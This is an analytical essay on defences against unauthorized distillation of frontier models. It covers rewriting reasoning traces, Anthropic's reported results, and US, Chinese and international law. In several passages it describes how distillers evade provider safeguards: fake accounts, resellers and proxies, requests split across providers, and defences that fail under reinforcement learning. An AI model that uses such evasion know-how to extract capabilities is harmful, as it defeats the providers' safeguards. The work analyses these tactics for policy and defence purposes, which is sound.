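Encryption doesn't protect text that the customer can read. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change that text so that people can still use it but a student model learns little from it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrote the teacher model's reasoning before the customer saw it. The rewriting had to keep the final answer correct and the reasoning coherent.

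Let $T$ be the teacher as it normally answers and $T_R$ the teacher with its reasoning rewritten. $S_{\text{clean}}$ is a student trained on the original reasoning and $S_R$ one trained on the rewritten version. The aim is

$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_R) > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_R) \le \epsilon$$

where Acc is accuracy on a test, $\delta$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small. In other words, the student should lose a lot and the paying customer very little.

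The method depends on the instruction that tells the second model how to rewrite. Ma and colleagues found that a plain description of the goal already worked well, then searched for something better:

1. A language model proposes several new instructions.
2. For each one, the researchers rewrite a set of reasoning traces and train a few small stand-in students on the result.
3. They compare these students with others trained on the original traces.
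4. The language model sees the scores and proposes another batch.

With $n$ stand-in students, the score of an instruction $p$ is their average loss of accuracy:

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{Acc}(S_{i,\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_{i,p})\right]$$

If one student model falls from 60% to 20% and another from 50% to 25%, the instruction's score is the average drop, 32.5 points. The students are stand-ins because a provider doesn't know what kind of model a distiller will train.

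The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving students below 20% on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the bad reasoning more thoroughly. Students trained on paraphrased versions of the rewritten traces did even worse.

The rewriting also improved the teacher's own answers, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. The teacher had only 7 billion parameters, while the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was roughly seventeen times as large. A company like Anthropic might not see the same gain, because the company with the best model has no stronger one to correct it. It would also have to pay for a second model to rewrite every trace, and its customers might wait longer.

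Still, the method preserved the teacher's usefulness to users much better than two earlier ones. Antidistillation sampling shifts the teacher's output toward tokens expected to harm a stand-in student model, and DOGe retrains the teacher's final layer to make its output harder to learn from. Both considerably reduced the teacher's accuracy and sometimes produced unnatural text. However, Ma and colleagues measured usefulness mainly by whether the final answer was right. The same changes that harm a student model could also mislead a person who reads the reasoning to learn from it or check a calculation.

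The student models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters and learned only by supervised fine-tuning, so there is little reason to expect the same losses in a model like Kimi K3. Correct final answers also remain valuable, because a distiller that wants working code, or wants Claude to grade another model's attempts, doesn't necessarily need the reasoning.

How much a test of this kind shows also depends on its assumptions about the distiller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers state two of these assumptions as numbers. The query budget is how many times the distiller can call the model, and the data budget is how many different questions it has available. Most published tests set the two equal, with one call for each question in a benchmark. A distiller with a million calls and 10,000 good questions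 could collect a hundred answers to each question, which may defeat a defence that works when the distiller has only one answer to each.

Libon and colleagues warn that a company might cite a defence to support a claim of regulatory compliance when nobody has specified what the defence was supposed to withstand. If a provider tells a regulator that it has "anti-distillation protection", the regulator should therefore ask how many requests and questions the testers allowed. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba was far larger than anything researchers have assumed in academic tests.

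*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seemed effective straight after distillation stopped working once the student model was trained further with reinforcement learning.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to alter answers subtly, but only for suspected distillers. Most customers are unaffected, so a provider could accept a larger loss of quality in the altered answers than if it changed everyone's. But mistakes about who is a distiller become much more serious.

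Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, and a classifier flags all of those requests and 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 1,000 from distillers and 999 from honest customers. If the provider altered its answers to flagged requests, about half the altered answers would go to honest customers. The provider can reduce these errors by waiting for several signs of distillation from the same account, but the distiller gets more unaltered answers in the meantime.

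A customer who receives a subtly worse answer may put it into a product or a scientific paper without realizing it is worse, whereas one whose request is blocked knows about it and can complain. A distiller may be more likely to notice than an ordinary customer, since the agencies themselves report that Chinese developers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Javaheri and colleagues make a related objection to leaving things out of answers, arguing that removing steps from a proof harms a mathematician as much as a distiller.

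Proxies make the problem worse because they mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If a provider altered every answer that went to a suspected proxy, it would also mislead people who only wanted help with their code. Those people may be breaking the provider's terms by using a proxy, but the provider could enforce its terms by refusing their requests, without giving anyone bad information. Secretly altering answers is easiest to defend when the provider already has enough evidence to close the account, but closing it may then be the better choice.

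### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's October results are the best public evidence on whether defences work against real distillers. The company said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It also said the amount of data distillers harvested had fallen by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this was measured in reasoning tokens.

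Distillers could lose nearly all of Claude's hidden reasoning and still collect its finished code, summaries and grades, so the figure doesn't mean that they get 90 to 99% fewer answers. The measure makes sense for Anthropic, which considers the reasoning the most valuable part, but it covers only part of what student models learn from.

Anthropic describes the evidence as early. It also acknowledges that some developers have to update their software and that the classifier blocks a small share of legitimate requests. More fundamentally, a provider can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning, all visible to Anthropic, and now take 5 that it sees and 15 by a method it hasn't discovered. Anthropic would report a 95% cut when the real cut was 80%. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but an outside body would need access to Anthropic's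 traffic to rule it out.

Even a real cut of that size might leave a distiller with plenty of training data. It would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million, which is still more than the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the cut in reasoning tokens, not exchanges.

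Counting tokens gives a less clear answer. If each of Alibaba's exchanges added 1,000 new tokens, the original total would be 151 billion, and the cut would reduce it to between 1.5 and 15 billion. DeepSeek's set for the R1 students had 4.3 billion. Alibaba would have over three times as much after a 90% cut, but only about a third as much after a 99% cut, and Anthropic's early evidence doesn't settle which it is.

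Cutting the number of exchanges also slows the distiller down. In July DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, enough to match the size of the R1 set in less than a day. That would take a little over nine days with 90% fewer exchanges and about three months with 99% fewer, by which time the teacher might no longer be one of the best models available. Defences that can't prevent distillation may still keep student models further behind, as long as distillers can't get their answers elsewhere.

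### The least guarded provider

Distillers can switch to another provider, and Anthropic says Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards frustrated it. Suppose three companies have equally good models and a distiller takes 100 million tokens from each. If only one company blocks 95% of its share, the distiller can buy the missing 95 million from the other two and still get 300 million. If all three block 95% and the distiller has no other source, it gets 15 million.

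One company's defences help more when its model is clearly better than the alternatives, because a distiller that turns to a weaker model may get less useful answers, particularly for the hardest tasks. The company with the best model can therefore hinder distillers somewhat by acting alone, but less so once a competitor with weaker defences catches up.

Providers have a commercial incentive to tolerate distillation, because distillers pay for what they use. According to 许, Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. A competitor that does nothing saves the cost of building defences and can collect some of that revenue. It may lose later, when distillers use its answers to build a rival model, but its competitors share that loss while it keeps all of the payments. Anthropic admits that doing nothing is easier, and it published its methods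 partly to persuade other developers, cloud platforms and companies that host models to adopt similar ones.

The agencies want providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, because a campaign that looks small to each company may be large in total. If a distiller divides 40,000 similar requests equally among four providers, each sees only 10,000. Anthropic already shares some of its findings, though antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate.

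Companies that receive shared warnings don't have to act on them, and one gap is enough to let capabilities through. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has gained capabilities from an American model, others can freely distil that developer's model. They don't need to get past any American company's defences, and they don't need an account if the first developer has published its weights.

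## What national law reaches and what it misses

A provider state that can't count on its companies' defences can apply the law at four points: the query to the closed model, the answers the distiller collects, the training run, and the weights the developer publishes. American law is most useful against the query.

### Contracts, copyright and secrets

AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict training competing models on their outputs. A customer who breaks these terms can lose the account and face a lawsuit. But the terms bind only those who agreed to them. If a developer buys access through a reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller or a fictitious person. A firm that buys transcripts from a data vendor hasn't agreed to the terms, and neither has anyone who downloads the student model.

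The number of small buyers is another problem. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found vendors openly reselling access to American models on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. No provider is going to sue that many people, and an American judgment is hard to collect from someone whose money is in China.

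Copyright doesn't depend on an agreement, so in principle it could still apply after the answers are sold to someone else, but the answers may not be copyrighted at all. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a machine-made picture. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but gave it to the user who had written the prompts. On that reasoning, any rights in Claude's answers would belong to the distiller.

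Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The American statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret and reverse engineering as a proper one, and distillation through fake accounts is arguably both. Khawam writes in Just Security that whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as secrets is a novel question, and the same doubt applies to a 2022 law that allows sanctions for trade secret theft. Claude's hidden reasoning is probably the strongest candidate for protection, but publication tends to end that protection, so people who innocently download a student model face little risk under trade secret law.

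The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't commit this crime by using that information for a forbidden purpose. An honest account holder who trains a rival model therefore probably breaks only a contract. A developer that uses a false identity to get around a ban on its country faces more legal risk, because the provider never agreed to give it access. For that reason, Khawam thinks this law may fit better than trade secret law, but he adds that indictments against people in China would be hard to enforce under either.

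In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) concludes that the computer-fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. Both were written for intrusions and leaks, and neither makes it an offence to train a model on text bought from someone else without knowing how they obtained it.

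### Is an answer an export?

Unlike lawsuits and prosecutions, export controls apply in advance. A company needs a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

Export controls are simplest for physical goods. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its classification, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. The rules also cover technology, meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing controlled technology to Shanghai is an export, and showing it to a Chinese citizen in California generally counts as one too. The rules mostly exempt "published" information, which anyone can obtain without restriction. When OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss, it did not have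 to stop Chinese developers from downloading them.

In January 2025, BIS created an export control specifically for closed models' weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control covered closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations and, according to the law firm King & Spalding, excluded open-weight models entirely. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 BIS formally deleted the entry for weights. The rules no longer single out the weights of powerful models, though a company could still need a licence to send its weights to a restricted buyer.

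An API answer sent from a server in Virginia to Shanghai crosses a border, but the dispute is over whether export rules control it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce had consistently held that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. On that view, a Chinese company that queries an American model is in much the same position as one that uses an American website.

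In June 2026 Commerce took the opposite position toward Anthropic. It sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells a single firm that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Commerce treated API access to Anthropic's newest models as a controlled "release" and applied the order to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't identify the products that the models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. Tech Policy Press makes the more basic objection that Congress and Commerce designed these powers for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can call a model at any time. The letter didn't keep Claude Fable 5 off the market for long, since the model was on public sale from 1 July.

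One argument for Commerce's new position is that a customer with access to a model can distil it. A Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing model access to ordinary software. Companies usually distribute programs as object code, the form a computer runs, and a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code the programmers wrote. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States nevertheless exclude object code. The essay argues that if object code isn't a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct the source code, model access shouldn't be one just because someone could distil the model. This is a good reply to a rule that covers every foreign customer, but it is less persuasive for a developer that has already been caught extracting a model's abilities on a large scale.

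The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested assessing a model's answers one by one. An answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled product. Just Security gives the examples of code for a missile guidance system and schematics for an advanced radar component. These could fall under the civilian rules or the separate rules for defence technology, regardless of how the law treats model weights.

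This theory fits the existing definitions more easily, but it would cover very little distillation. Distillers mostly ask for software fixes and worked reasoning, and few of those answers would need a licence. Kaunismaa and colleagues also found that training a student model on harmless chemistry answers made it better at tasks connected with chemical weapons. A control based on each answer's content would not cover any of that training data.

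### Renting the chips

Export controls restrict the training run more effectively, because training needs chips. But a Chinese developer can avoid importing them by renting American chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and sending its data there. The House has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act to deal with this, but it stalled in the Senate both times, according to the consultancy Timewell.

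BIS has now attached conditions to the chips themselves. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre switches to such customers later, and that operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites. Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

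The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small for building a frontier model but ample for many distillation jobs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. DeepSeek's largest R1 student had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 4.3 billion tokens two or three times over, which took between $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ and $5.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could do that in three to five hours. Fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K3 would take much longer, and its initial training and reinforcement learning would take longer still. The rule may therefore slow the development of strong student models, but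 it won't stop someone from fine-tuning a medium-sized one.

The rule covers computing power, not model outputs. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop people using remote access to advanced chips and servers to get around existing restrictions. A developer with no American chips could query Claude without breaking this rule, and a licence to rent such chips doesn't include the right to train on Claude's answers. The rule also doesn't cover chips already inside China, including smuggled ones, although other rules forbid the smuggling.

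### Washington's measures against distillation

The first federal policy aimed at distillation was a White House memo, NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026. Kratsios promised to share information about foreign campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate and develop good defences, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memo is a policy statement without binding force, as The Next Web notes, and no sanctions came with it. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition around it, in line with American interests.

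Congress had started its own response a week earlier. The main bill is the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the outputs.

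Because the last condition is enough by itself, a customer who uses a real name and pays the full price could commit an "attack" by breaking a contract. The bill covers any foreign person who attacks an American company's closed model in this way, so a French start-up could be put on the same public list as Alibaba. Maldonado objects that companies write their own terms, change them often and forbid some things that pose little security risk. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction, as well as a public summary of the evidence against each listed firm.

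The definition may also be too narrow to cover a developer that buys transcripts, because it concerns how someone queried the model, and the buyer hasn't queried anything. The bill's separate category for people who run fraudulent account networks covers selling access to accounts, but it doesn't clearly cover selling transcripts.

Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from the volume and coordination of its queries, or from a match between their timing and another model's development. The government would have to identify the attackers within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If firms carried out or helped with further attacks, a committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The president could also freeze the identified firms' property, but wouldn't have to. Khawam defends this discretion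 in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, arguing that a government can bargain with a sanction it can still hold back.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 in April to approve an amended version of the bill, according to The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

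#### Sanctions that have not come

In July, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", as Fedasiuk recounts. Commerce had also considered using the Entity List, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Commerce had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee were still recommending that the government impose costs on illicit extraction.

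The legal standard for a listing is low. Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a firm's activities are contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. But a listing might have little effect on distillation, because it restricts exports, and an API answer might not count as one.

The US Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic says Zhipu was still collecting Claude's answers on a large scale in the summer of 2026. The House committees report that NIST, the US standards agency, has called Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it still trained and published the model.

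Blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would go further, since they forbid Americans from almost all dealings with the target, including the sale of services. Khawam acknowledges that they would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. The Act also exempts trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Whether a free file of model weights qualifies for the exemption is an open question.

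Officials have considered other ways to restrict Chinese models inside the United States. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another idea was to use export controls, which Just Security calls puzzling because a business that downloads a Chinese model is importing it.

#### Government purchases and the defence bill

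Congress has agreed more easily on what the government itself may use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Zhou points out that it would also cover software built on those models, so an American company could lose federal customers if its product contains one.

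The annual defence bill could impose a similar restriction on the Defense Department. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Section 1651 of the Senate version would bar the department from buying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

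Section 1651 explicitly mentions distillation, but with the restricted model as the teacher rather than the student. It would also bar "derivative" models, meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by distillation, fine-tuning or similar methods. An American model trained on Qwen's answers could therefore count as Chinese. The Pentagon would have to decide how much is "substantial" for models like Nvidia's Nemotron, which build on Chinese ones. Like Anthropic, it would also have difficulty tracing a student model to its teacher.

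#### Sharing warnings between competitors

Antitrust law makes providers wary of comparing suspicious accounts, because competitors who discuss which customers to refuse risk violating it. Bloomberg reported in April that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have shared only limited information about distillation for this reason. Khawam thinks narrow exchanges of security information would probably be upheld in court. But courts weigh benefits against harm to competition case by case, and cautious company lawyers won't want their company to be the first one tested. Khawam's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like their 2014 one, which reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

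The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill from October, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

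### The law where the weights come out

China has legal control over the developer's use of the answers and its decision to publish, two steps that the United States can barely regulate. On paper, China's rules give distillers some reason for caution. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services require training data to come from lawful sources and forbid infringement of intellectual property. An amended competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from obtaining or using another business's lawfully held data by fraud or by evading technical protections.

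If a model's answers count as such data, the fake accounts that Anthropic describes could also be illegal in China. That would give Chinese officials a way to act on the willingness they expressed in Chengdu. But an American company would have to convince a Chinese court that it had suffered competitive harm in a market it refuses to serve. China's commerce ministry has already called that refusal an abuse.

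Official Chinese policy mostly encourages both distillation and open release, even if the government has not asked developers to use false names. Reuters found official encouragement for distillation, though not of American models in particular, and the House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt research and development not offered to that public, so they don't squarely cover a developer that publishes weights for people abroad to run. The accompanying safety tests focus on political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. Under a 2024 national AI safety framework, developers should keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, but the framework is guidance and carries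 no penalties. Neither document requires developers to test, before publishing a model, whether it can help with weapons, and American federal law doesn't require this either.

Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The House committees present this as part of a plan to make money from users who depend on Chinese AI, and it may have nothing to do with weapons. But it would be the only measure discussed here that could stop a distilled model's weights from becoming public.

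Once a model's weights are published, a government can limit what its own agencies buy and punish people who use the model to commit crimes, but it can't make a private user in a third country delete the weights. The table shows how little law applies at that point.

| Link | Laws that may apply | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Contract; computer-fraud law if the accounts are fake; blocking sanctions, if the president imposes them | Developers hidden behind resellers; defendants in China |
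| The collected answers | Trade secret law, perhaps, for hidden reasoning; export control if an answer contains controlled technology; Chinese competition law, perhaps | Most ordinary answers; transcripts bought from vendors |
| The training run | Chip export controls, including the November 2026 rule on remote access | Chips already in China; smaller runs; where the training data came from |
| The published weights | Limits on government use, many of them still proposals; Chinese limits on release, if Beijing adopts them | Private users; every copy already downloaded |

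## What a state owes when its firms' capabilities reappear abroad

If someone used a distilled open-weight model to make a nerve agent, the state whose firm built the original model would probably not be responsible under international law as of December 2026, as long as it had made a serious effort to stop the extraction. The state where the distilled model was released would be harder to defend because it could have stopped publication, but no treaty clearly forbids what it allowed. Both conclusions rest on general rules and on treaties about biological weapons, chemical weapons and rifles, because governments do not seem to have agreed on any binding rule about AI that helps people build weapons.

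### The nearest existing rules

The best-known negotiations on AI and weapons are the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They ended in November with a commitment, weakened by Russia's opposition, to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those regulations would cover weapons that choose their own targets, not chatbots that explain how to make a weapon. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen that treaty must cover AI-enabled risks. The treaty's members have not adopted this proposal.

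The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. But the Act regulates companies, and the United States and China have made no commitments under it. Members of the 2001 Budapest Convention must make it a crime to supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences. A general-purpose model that is also good at hacking is unlikely to meet that description, and China is not a member.

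A weapons-assistance prohibition would therefore be new. If governments adopted one without specifying what it required of them, lawyers would fill the gaps using the general law of state responsibility.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the law of state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as reflecting binding custom. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

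Ministries, courts, legislatures and armies are organs of the state, so their official acts are acts of the state. Private companies are not state organs, so their conduct becomes the state's mainly if the law gives them governmental powers, if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

The test for control is strict. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied it to Serbia over the July 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys. Serbia had financed that army and paid some of its officers. The court found that this support did not make the killings Serbia's own act, because nobody had shown that Serbia gave instructions for them or had effective control over that particular operation.

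By that standard, Anthropic's sale of answers to a disguised Moonshot account is not an act of the United States, and Moonshot's use of the answers is not an act of China. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Neither awareness nor Beijing's general encouragement of distillation and open-source AI amounts to instructions.

Reuters found Chinese military researchers training defence systems on American models' outputs. An army is an organ of the state, so if the researchers did this as part of their official work, it was an act of China. But it does not meet the second condition for state responsibility, a breach of an international obligation, because no international rule forbids an army to train a model on a foreign chatbot's answers.

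Usually a private company does the extracting or the publishing. The state can then be responsible only for its own failure to act, and only if it had a duty to prevent what the company did.

### What Serbia failed to do

Serbia lost on exactly this point. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ (2007) held that it had not committed the genocide or been an accomplice to it, but had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. That duty is "one of conduct and not one of result": a state need not succeed, but it must use all means reasonably available to it. The judges explained what this involves:

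1. The duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk.
2. How much the state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which in turn depends on distance, political and other links, and what international law allows it to do.
3. The state breaks the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped.
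4. It is responsible only if the event it should have tried to prevent actually happens.

An accomplice has to know that genocide is under way or about to begin, and nobody proved that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. For the duty to prevent genocide, the court found it enough that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger. In 1993 the court had ordered Belgrade to ensure that groups under its influence committed no genocide. On 14 July 1995 the EU negotiator Carl Bildt told President Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to let aid agencies in. Serbia could not show that it had then taken any initiative to prevent genocide.

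Belgrade said it had been powerless. The judges did not believe it, and they added that a state cannot escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed. Several states acting together might succeed where one would not, so each has to do its part. A state therefore cannot justify doing nothing about distillation on the ground that no single measure would stop it.

Causation became relevant again when the court considered compensation. The court could not conclude that Serbian action would have prevented the massacre, so it declared that Serbia had broken its duty but awarded Bosnia no money for that breach.

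Under the fourth requirement, a state that ignores the risk has done nothing wrong if the harm never occurs, which seems odd if the duty begins with the risk. A commentary on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog, suggests that the judges saw the possible contradiction, and notes that others have criticised it. Forlati objects in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that courts usually work out what a positive duty requires case by case, but the ICJ declined to do so and held states responsible only for manifest breaches. That leaves little guidance for a government that acted but perhaps did too little.

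The table compares the duty in *Bosnia v. Serbia* with a duty of result and with a duty to adopt particular laws or controls, which many weapons treaties also contain.

| What happens | Duty to try to prevent an attack | Duty to ensure that no attack occurs | Duty to adopt controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state adopts good controls; an attack occurs anyway | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| The state ignores warnings; an attack occurs | Broken | Broken | Broken |
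| The state ignores warnings; no attack occurs | Not broken | Kept | Broken |

For distillation, much depends on what counts as the event. An attack may come years after the extraction, or never. If the event is a model giving real help to someone who wants a weapon, it may happen unseen on a private computer. The publication of a dangerous model would be much easier to prove, because it happens in public on a known date.

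The judgment does not automatically apply to AI, because the judges were interpreting one treaty about the gravest of crimes and said they were not setting a rule for every duty to prevent. The same court stated a more general rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in Albanian waters. How far this rule applies online is disputed. UN members have endorsed a similar but voluntary norm for cyberspace, and the United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation of this kind. Selling a programming answer also does not violate another state's rights. The general rule therefore gives a provider state some reason to be careful, but no clear duty to stop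 distillation.

### What existing weapons rules cover

#### Biological weapons

In Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise not to transfer biological agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". That list does not cover a page of reasoning about protein folding, although "indirectly" could describe the chain from closed model to open download.

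The second half of the article covers more kinds of help than the first, but fewer recipients. States also promise not to assist "in any way", but the text names only states, groups of states and international organisations as recipients. The members have since agreed at their review conferences that the article also covers recipients inside countries. The promise still concerns only what the state does, so a company's sale to a foreign developer would count only if it were attributable to the state.

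Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons, including by private actors, on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Suppose answers from an American company's model help to train a Chinese model, and a man in a third country downloads the Chinese model to help him make a toxin. His government has a duty to stop him. The United States and China have no such duty under Article IV unless part of the weapons work takes place within their jurisdiction, and training a general-purpose model is not weapons work in the ordinary sense.

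A releasing state could also cite Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. A published model can be very useful to a vaccine laboratory. The treaty has no inspectors or other verification system to decide when an exchange exceeds what the treaty allows.

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the widest wording of the four precedents. Under Article I, states promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes a lone terrorist, and "in any way" can include providing information. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the state itself may not do, and to enforce the ban with criminal penalties.

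An American company that knowingly explained to a customer how to make sarin would therefore commit the kind of act the United States has to punish. A provider whose model is distilled doesn't know it is helping to make a weapon, and usually hasn't explained how to make one. If it sold harmless chemistry answers, like those in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, to a customer it believed honest, it would be hard to say that it had assisted in making a weapon. Criminal laws normally require some knowledge of what the help is for, and governments have never treated ordinary chemistry textbooks as a breach of the treaty.

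The developer that releases the model is slightly more exposed to prosecution. If its own tests showed that the model gave novices substantial help with nerve agents, and it published the model anyway, a prosecutor could argue that it knew it would be assisting someone. The usual defense would be that publishing a general tool isn't the same as helping a particular person commit a crime, and the treaty doesn't settle the question.

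The convention also forbids states from transferring the most dangerous listed chemicals to a third state after receiving them from another member. This rule is hard to apply to models distilled from other distilled models, because it depends on the chemical staying the same. A developer that trains on Claude's answers passes on new weights, none of which belong to Claude.

#### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

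Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in spinning machines called centrifuges. He obtained designs for the centrifuges and took them home to Pakistan, which used the knowledge in its nuclear programme. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Malaysian factory that made the parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

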